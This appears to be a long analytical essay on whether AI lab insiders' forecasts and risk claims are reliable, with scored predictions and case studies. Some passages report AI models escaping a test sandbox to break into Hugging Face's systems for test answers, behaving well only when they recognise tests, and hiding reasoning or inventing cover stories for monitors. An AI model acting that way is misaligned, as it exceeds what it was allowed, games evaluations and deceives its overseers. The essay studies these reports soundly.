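The defence works best for predicting more failures of the same kind. Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires knowing how often small failures grow into enormous ones, and no one has watched that happen with AI. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its supports. Their experience of other fires hadn't taught them how that building would behave. Similarly, an AI system much stronger than any before it could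 behave in ways that experience with today's models hasn't taught insiders to expect.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from near misses. When monitoring catches a model bypassing a safeguard, one employee may conclude that the monitoring works and another that the model is dangerous, much as NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the risk of flying the space shuttle before the loss of Challenger. More near misses won't resolve the disagreement if both employees can interpret each new one to fit what they already think.

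Some of the feedback may be as misleading as the typhoid doctor's. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, staff may learn to trust a fix that only taught it to behave well in tests it recognises. Staff whose job is to provoke bad behaviour may make the opposite error, because they see a great deal of it and may come to overestimate how common it is in ordinary use.

Years without a catastrophe do little to correct anyone's estimate either. Suppose AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone each decade, spread evenly over the years. Humanity would still have a 97% chance of surviving any three years. With a risk of 0.1% per decade, that chance would be 99.97%. Three safe years are almost equally likely in both cases, so they hardly favour one estimate over the other. They are even weaker evidence if the danger comes only with much stronger systems, as most worried insiders expect.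 A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave nobody to learn from it.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so they don't rule out reaching a good estimate of catastrophic risk by explicit reasoning. Hubinger may have reached his 10% estimate that way. But if he did, he can write the argument down and outsiders can check it.

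## Scoring the predictions labs made about their own systems

Lab staff have predicted what their own systems would do by particular dates. Some of those dates have passed, so we can check those predictions now, whereas nobody can check Hubinger's 10% before 2036. If insiders have better evidence than outsiders, it should show most clearly in their predictions about their own systems.

### How to score a forecaster

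Scoring a prediction fairly requires its exact wording and deadline. If the prediction is "AI will soon write most code", both the forecaster and critics can decide afterwards what "soon", "most" and "code" meant. The scorer also needs to include forgotten forecasts, because people mainly repeat spectacular hits and embarrassing misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, shows how to do this by grading all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

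Counting hits treats a forecaster who was 55% sure the same as one who was 99% sure. The Brier score takes confidence into account. Write the forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for one question is

(*p* − *o*)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table scores two invented forecasters, Ines and Tom.

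| Question | Happened? | Ines | Her score | Tom | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a hard mathematics exam | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| AI writes most of a lab's code | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| AI runs a shop at a profit | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A robot can clean any kitchen | No | 80% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Average | | 85% | 0.325 | 50% | 0.125 |

Ines would have scored better by answering 50% every time. She also tended to overestimate, giving an average probability of 85% when only half the events happened. But if journalists remembered only the first two questions, she would score 0.01 to Tom's 0.125 and look like a much better forecaster.

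Ines and Tom can be compared because they answered the same questions. A good score on easy questions proves little, so an insider's record is most informative when compared with an outsider's forecasts of the same events. But lab staff rarely give probabilities. They say they "expect" something or find it "plausible", and the scorer has to guess what probability they meant.

### Ninety per cent of the code

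In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. People often misquote this second statement as a firm prediction. The deadline for the 90% forecast was September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* audited the forecast in October 2025. It charitably assumed that Amodei meant code at Anthropic, and counted lines merged into the company's codebase. AI was writing about 50% of these lines, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts might have brought the company's total close to 90%, but few listeners would have taken Amodei to mean that. The audit relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so it wasn't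 purely an outsider's view.

Amodei judged his prediction more favorably, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's claim than by the missed deadline, because he had an incentive to make his forecast look right and AI progress look fast. It advised readers to trust precise figures in Anthropic's official documents over remarks in interviews.

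Anthropic has since published several figures. The January figure comes from its *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, the May figure from its *When AI builds itself*, and the September figure from a securities filing reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
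| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, as Redwood Research estimated it |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code's assistance |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged code that Claude wrote |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote |

Anthropic therefore probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Redwood Research, an outsider, had guessed 9 to 15 months, which was much closer but probably also a little early. If Amodei meant everyone's code, he was much further off. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft had put AI's share of its code at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* found a share of about 29% for Python functions written in the United States.

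Redwood Research read Amodei's words as giving a probability of about 65% that AI would reach a 90% share by September 2025. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.42, while a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09. Although Amodei was wrong about the date, the share did move in the direction he predicted, and a forecaster who expected no change would also have done badly. Around the deadline, the true share was about 40 points below Amodei's figure and more than 40 points above its level before February.

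He has complained that people considered the forecast refuted because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He was right on that point, because the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced. According to Europa Press, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that volume, an engineer could write as much code by hand as in 2024, and it would make up only about 2% of their output.

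### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's boldest forecast also dates from March 2025, when it told the White House in its recommendations on AI policy that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had defined this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. In his definition, millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

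Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that the wording of Anthropic's prediction varied. In a blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027. In the submission, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Amodei acknowledged in his original essay that they might take much longer. The blog post implies a probability above 50%, while the submission and the essay are consistent with 25%.

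Redwood Research settled on 50% and proposed a test. The forecast has clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: carry out AI research with virtually no human help, carry out remote scientific research at most companies with equally little help, or automate most office jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood's analyst gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

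In early December 2026 the forecast is still open. The definition mentions proving unsolved theorems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November, so AI has met at least one part of it. But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it did not yet have AI capable of designing its own successor, and in its November filing that people still led the development of its models. It also warned in that filing that AI could "imminently" accelerate progress enough to meet the threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic based this judgement on models it expected to build and gave no deadline, so the warning can't be scored.

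Redwood Research also worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. By September 2026, AI would need to make research engineers five times as productive and usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months. The evidence in *Research acceleration* (2026) falls short of this, since over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's models may be ahead of OpenAI's, but probably not by enough to meet Redwood's milestones.

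However, the sceptical analyst was too cautious. The analyst had expected AI to make engineers about 1.75 times as productive by the end of 2026 and to handle tasks that take people nearly a day. By March, AI was completing some programming projects that would have taken people months or years, if it could easily check its own results. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the analyst admitted underestimating this and nearly doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. AI's judgement about which ideas to pursue had improved more slowly. Kokotajlo and other forecasters moved their own dates to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic, so 6% looks too low in hindsight even if Anthropic misses its date.

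Anthropic will score 0.25 on the assumed 50% whether or not the forecast comes true. Redwood's analyst will score 0.004 if it fails and 0.88 if it comes true. A single failure wouldn't discredit Anthropic, since events with a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time. It would matter more if Anthropic refused to admit the failure. Lockwood, who collects such statements, quotes Amodei saying in 2026 that he suspected powerful AI would arrive in "much less than 5 years". A fair scorer would count that as a new forecast and still score the old one.

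### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set itself the target of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. Altman thought this "plausible", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the company's dates might be quite wrong. These statements are closer to a plan than a forecast, but they include a deadline.

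On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the research intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day its human researchers worked, and they succeeded at harder tasks than in January.

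Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result, and that much of its evidence was about spending. The objection is fair. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of computing a day on agents, which shows how much people used them but not how good the work was. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described the 3.1 workdays as days of "research output", although OpenAI had measured only how long agents ran, including any time when they produced nothing useful.

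Still, the claim is believable. In July, The Information reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He has an interest in praising his employer's model, but "most tasks" is a modest claim about a job he knows well. The definition also requires only well-defined work under supervision, and OpenAI's records are better evidence of that than of independent research. OpenAI probably met its target, but a lab can influence whether it does so by directing staff towards the target and deciding what counts as meeting it. Meeting it is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than a correct prediction about a rival's system would be.

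### Other hits and misses

jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, collects and grades AI predictions each year. Most predictions about 2025 in the collection overestimated AI progress. But jessicata warns of a selection effect, because people who expect something dramatic are more likely to make a memorable prediction. The table shows a few from people at frontier labs or recently at one. jessicata graded the two about 2025, and later events supply the results for the others.

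| Forecaster | Prediction | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, who founded xAI (2024) | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |
| Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 (2025) | AI able to cause a disaster with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage will arrive in 2025 | Probably false | Too fast |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic (2025) | AI will work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Roughly true | Little |
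| OpenAI (2025) | AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | True, but much too modest | Too slow |

OpenAI's prediction shows that labs sometimes understate what is coming. The company predicted very small discoveries, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Outsiders' forecasts can also fail by being too specific. AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. That forecast scored 0.36, although the Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium problem and was proved less than a year after the deadline.

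Schrittwieser was right, but an outsider could have made the same prediction by extending METR's public trend. In late 2025 that trend pointed to sixteen-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and so to roughly eight-hour tasks by the middle of the year. By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about twelve hours.

Four cases are too few to show which way insiders' errors lean, especially since the collector picked them because they were striking. Some outsiders in the same collection did better, and others did worse. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four tasks from a list of hard ones by the end of 2025. Another outsider, jessicata, wrongly expected AI to keep failing at a certain word puzzle or something close to it.

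### How outsiders did on the same kind of question

A tournament avoids much of this selection because the organisers choose the questions in advance and keep every answer. The largest on existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. It paid them for accuracy and good arguments, and wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other.

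By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Combined forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but they didn't clearly beat the formula either.

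Both groups expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved. The first three tests cover competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading long texts. The last is winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, which AI did in July 2025.

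| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible. The experts did somewhat better on all four results, which is slight evidence that knowing a field helps. They weren't necessarily lab insiders, however, so this advantage came from expertise rather than access to unpublished results.

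The climate questions suggest that the experts may have led on AI because experts tend to expect rapid progress in the technologies they study. Since AI did progress rapidly, that tendency would have made their forecasts more accurate even if they had no special insight. On the climate questions, experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the true cost was $7.50.

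Outsiders' forecasts have improved since 2022. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the median forecaster expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. The clear misses were again underestimates. On simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking, an ability obviously relevant to risk, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

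Some former insiders have erred in both directions. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario with a rough median of 2028 for AI that could do all of a top lab's coding. He later postponed his estimate for a similar milestone to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how he then moved it up to mid-2028. We would expect someone who follows the evidence to revise in both directions, but a person with a fixed bias towards alarm would have had little reason to postpone the date.

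### Whether a good record on capabilities carries over to risk

The tournament's participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After months of debate, the median AI expert still put it at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The two groups had read each other's arguments, and the superforecasters had a financial stake in their predictions, but neither group changed its estimate much.

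The better short-term forecasters disagreed about extinction, so outsiders can't simply adopt their view. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no significant link between accuracy and views on any long-term risk. Only 38 questions had answers, and many of those weren't about AI, so the analysis could have missed a weak link. But the tournament doesn't yet support the claim that good forecasters are more worried, or that they are less worried.

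Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve deserves more trust on one part of a risk estimate, the capability step in Carlsmith's calculation. A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance should raise their estimate for that step. But the superforecasters who worked through the same steps in 2023 mostly doubted that AI would take over, and the result of a mathematics contest doesn't test whether it would.

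Errors about timing could carry over more directly. If insiders usually expect things too soon, as Amodei did with code, Hubinger's ten-year limit may be too short even if he is right about the danger. But one well-documented case isn't enough to justify adjusting anyone's dates by a fixed amount, and OpenAI expected discoveries later than they came.

The Brier score can't distinguish between forecasts of extinction as well as it can between forecasts about code. If humanity is still here in 2100, the expert who said 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecaster who said 0.38% will score 0.00001. Both scores are almost perfect, so this one outcome would barely separate the two forecasters, even though one estimate was about eight times the other.

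Brundage's forecast is one of the few about danger whose deadline has passed, but it is hard to grade because he predicted what AI would be able to do, not that a disaster would happen. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI has reached roughly human-level general intelligence, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Labs could build a record sooner by publishing probabilities for smaller harms that outsiders can observe within a year, such as a model breaking out of a test environment and damaging another company's systems.

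## Checking past appeals to evidence outsiders could not see

Anyone could check the prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 once that date arrived. Lab staff also sometimes say that evidence inside the lab supports a claim, but don't show it. Some of that evidence has since become public, so outsiders can work out how often such claims deserved to be believed.

For each case, an outsider should record what the person claimed, what they withheld, what came out later, who checked it, and whether the facts and the interpretation each held up. Suppose a lab says that its model broke into a bank's test network and is therefore too dangerous to release. The break-in may be real even if the conclusion is wrong. The outsider should also separate capability claims, about what a system can do, from danger claims, about the harm that will follow. Running the system can usually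 settle a capability claim, but a danger claim is harder to settle. If a lab holds back a model and no harm comes, the warning may have been wrong, or holding the model back may have prevented the harm.

### From GPT-2 to the end of 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The company published samples and a small version but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two graduate students had built and published their own copy. Outsiders could now see that the samples had represented the model fairly, so the capability claim held. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the danger claim failed for GPT-2 itself, although OpenAI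 had presented it as a precaution, not a prediction. Its broader worry about machine-written spam looks more justified now than it did in 2019.

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and he published a conversation in which it described its feelings. He had edited the transcript, but nobody seriously disputed that LaMDA could talk this way. Google released a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public in March 2023, and it was indeed fluent.

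Lemoine's interpretation held up much less well. Google staff with the same access investigated his claim and rejected it, and Lemoine said his view rested on his religious beliefs. Google had an interest in rejecting the claim, and there is no agreed test for sentience, so it is fairer to call the claim unsupported than refuted. Still, his access can't explain his conclusion, because colleagues with the same access reached the opposite one.

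In November 2024, after reports that labs were having trouble with their next models, Sam Altman posted that "there is no wall". He gave no evidence at the time. OpenAI had already released o1 after months of secrecy, and in December it announced results for the successor, o3. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, ran o3 and confirmed a score of 87.5% when the model used a large amount of computing. OpenAI had also said o3 could solve over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, but the version it released in April 2025 solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. That version was a different model and probably used less computing.

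Altman was right on the main point. Epoch AI later found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no speedup. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused their recent training on that kind of work.

### Two claims about mathematics

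In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI withheld the model but published the proofs. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded them, and any other mathematician could read them. The Olympiad's president pointed out that the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing OpenAI had used or whether people had helped. That week, the Olympiad's own graders gave Google DeepMind the same score, which made OpenAI's result easier to believe.

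A proof is unusually good evidence for a lab to offer, because a reader can check it without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. But checking that a proof is correct doesn't show that it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

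OpenAI had withheld very little in this case. GPT-5 and the problems were both public, so outsiders could refute the claim almost at once. If Weil had described an unreleased model and unnamed problems, outsiders might have believed him for months. The error is also weak evidence of what AI could do a year later, by which time, as Mills notes, an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of mathematical results.

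### Claude Mythos

Anthropic made a much larger appeal to unseen evidence on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

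Anthropic's own staff gave the technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would help attackers. Security researchers normally withhold details until flaws are patched, so the secrecy alone is no reason for suspicion. The Anthropic team also reported a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model had turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

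Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings so that outsiders could check them later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document by a standard formula. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and see whether it matches the one published earlier. A match proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash and hasn't changed it since, but not that the flaw it describes was real or serious.

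The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model directly. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, says that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model completed 16. However, the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers couldn't say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version in May. That version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had beaten before,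 in 3 of 10.

Other outsiders were less impressed. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos, never received it, and eventually got a report from someone else who had run the model on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) explains that Stenberg's team judged only one to be real, and it was minor. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he said it might do much better on other software.

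These two results conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly measured different abilities. The curl scan tested whether Mythos could *find* flaws in a program that people and machines had already searched very thoroughly, while the British tests mostly measured whether it could carry out an attack. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's previous model was already good at finding flaws but nearly useless at turning them into attacks, so the larger jump should have been in attacking, where the British tests did find one. Whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws remained in dispute. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that it was and complained that Anthropic was just saying "trust us". But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier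 version with Anthropic's previous model. That comparison comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, and the company presumably chose its best examples.

The flaws have mostly proved real. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic hired those firms, and their count includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the software's developers probably won't fix. The dashboard also covers other Claude models. Anthropic had sent developers 5,087 findings, about 63% of them without the outside check, and developers had fixed only 629.

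The claim that the flaws were serious has weakened as more independent people have judged it. The three sets of figures cover different samples, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Who rated the flaws | How their ratings compared with the model's |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors, April | Exactly the same in 89% of 198 reports |
| Mostly outside security firms, May | 62.4% of the flaws that the model rated high or critical were valid and that serious |
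| The software's own developers, by about September | The model rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, and developers rated 51.3% that way |

The last row comes from Garrity's (2026) *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an audit by a company that sells data on software flaws. Developers may play down flaws in their own work, so the true share could be higher. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws while its detailed list showed 202, and that the list had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. Even so, the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was probably right. If the outside firms' rate in May held for all 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical by then, about 3,900 of them were that serious. Anthropic's partners reported over ten thousand more in their own products.

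The capability claim mostly held, though it somewhat exaggerated severity. The danger claim is partly confirmed. Government testers showed that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network, but none of this evidence shows the severe damage that Anthropic feared. The early repairs may have prevented some of that damage.

### The July 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 the danger became real for two companies. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some safeguards reduced. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names the second company as Modal Labs.

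Outsiders had little need to trust OpenAI on its basic claim, because Hugging Face, a victim of the intrusion, had seen it for itself. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's disclosure also went against its own interests, though Hugging Face's announcement had made it risky for OpenAI to stay silent.

OpenAI's first account, which said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, was accurate but incomplete. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) revealed that the alert had come on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. It also said that an internal team had noticed models getting forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't understood what this meant. Axios'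 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

This counts against the knowledge explanation. Some OpenAI employees had private information about a real danger for more than a month, but nobody with the authority to act put the evidence together, and the company didn't recognise the danger in time. Outsiders then took the incident at least as seriously as the company did. In July, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have crossed one of OpenAI's own red lines. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

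OpenAI let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment and read about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, as Fortune (2026) also noted, which excluded the signs in May and part of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers couldn't assess the company's safeguards or the quality of its investigation, and they didn't see its report before publication. They could confirm how the models behaved that week, but not OpenAI's explanation of why it had failed to stop them.

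### What the settled cases have in common

| Case | What outsiders couldn't see | Who checked | Capability claim | Danger claim or other interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model | Anyone, after release | Held | Little misuse by the full release |
| LaMDA, 2022 | The model | Google staff, later the public | Held | Sentience unsupported |
| "No wall", 2024 | Results from new models | Outside testers | Held, though one score fell on retesting | None |
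| Olympiad, 2025 | The model and how it worked | Mathematicians | Held | None |
| Erdős problems, 2025 | Almost nothing | The website's owner | Failed | None |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | The model and most flaws | UK testers, security firms, developers | Mostly held, severity overstated | Partly confirmed |
| Break-ins, July 2026 | The model and internal records | Hugging Face, METR, Redwood Research | Held | Confirmed for break-ins of this kind |

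Lab staff were at least mostly right about what a system had done in six of the seven cases. Their record is worse on what the behavior meant. Only three of the cases include a claim about danger, and only one of those claims was fully confirmed. It concerned the break-ins, which had already done their damage when OpenAI described them. None of the cases tested a claim about extinction.

The details that later changed had also all favored the labs. The Erdős claim, the o3 score and the stated severity of Mythos's flaws each made a lab's model look more impressive than it was, and OpenAI's first account of the break-ins made its oversight look better than it was. The bias explanation predicts this pattern. But overstating the severity of the flaws made Mythos look more dangerous as well as more impressive.

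Seven cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and they have the same selection problem as remembered forecasts. Lemoine and Weil are famous because they were wrong. Suppose labs made 100 claims of this kind and 90 were true. If a writer remembered all 10 failures but only one in ten of the successes, the list would have 19 cases and a success rate of 47%. Selection can just as easily make a lab's record look better, because claims it quietly dropped never get onto the list. Outsiders can only settle a claim after the evidence comes out, and labs usually decide whether it does. The remedy is to log every such claim on the day someone makes it, including the dull ones, and to count those still without evidence a year later.

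### The warning of November 2026

Such a log should include a claim from 24 November 2026, when Mills reported for Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said that these models are far ahead of the public ones and that staff have found them difficult or impossible to control in tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

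Neither company's reply settles much. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Axios published no test results and didn't say how many employees it meant by "many". Two dozen sources are much better than one, but some may be repeating the same few colleagues, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

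Given the record of the earlier cases, outsiders should mostly believe insiders' claims about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so people can judge that model's mathematical ability from the proof. The claims about control are more like the claims about danger, and they need evidence that only the labs can release.

| What the sources say | What would support it | What would count against it |
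|---|---|---|
| Internal models are far more powerful | Outside testers find a lead over public models much larger than a few months of normal progress | The lead is about as large as a new model usually has |
| Staff can't reliably control them | With full safeguards on, escapes per thousand test runs stay level or rise after each fix | Escapes become rare, including in new kinds of test |
| They hide their reasoning from monitors | Outside reviewers with the raw records find serious misbehaviour that the monitors missed | Monitors catch nearly all the misbehaviour that reviewers find or deliberately set up |
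| Many employees think release is unsafe | A large share agree in an anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outsider | Only a few agree, and most staff replied |

Whether the labs release the models wouldn't show whether the report is right. A lab might keep a model in-house because it costs too much to run or gives its own researchers an advantage. It might also release one even if the report is right, since some of the sources fear that executives will put profit before safety. If a lab did release one of these models, it would need to show what had changed since November.

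The labs could start making the claim checkable before they are ready to publish anything. They could post hashes of their current test results, as Anthropic did with the flaws Mythos found, and commit to a date for revealing the results. They could also let outside reviewers choose which months to examine, so that a review wouldn't leave out the early signs as the July review did.

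## Comparing risk views across labs

The sources behind the November warning worked at two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, yet they described much the same danger. Outsiders can't see the labs' evidence, but they can compare what people at different labs conclude from it. The leading labs train similar models in similar ways, so their staff should have similar evidence. If that evidence drives their views of catastrophic risk, people at these labs should roughly agree. Large differences that last for years would suggest that culture, hiring or business interests shape their views instead.

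Outsiders can learn less from agreement between labs than from disagreement. Staff at different labs may agree because they have seen the same evidence, or because they studied together, read the same essays and want the same rules.

### Why honest experts should end up agreeing

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people's probability estimates must be equal under certain conditions. Both people must start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly when they learn something. Each must also know the other's current estimate, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and never share it.

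For example, suppose researchers at two labs both start by thinking that a new kind of model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. One runs a test whose result triples those odds, and raises their estimate to 25%. The other runs an unrelated test with a reassuring result, which multiplies the odds by 0.375, and lowers their estimate to 4%. When they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives 1 to 8, so both should revise their estimates to 11%.

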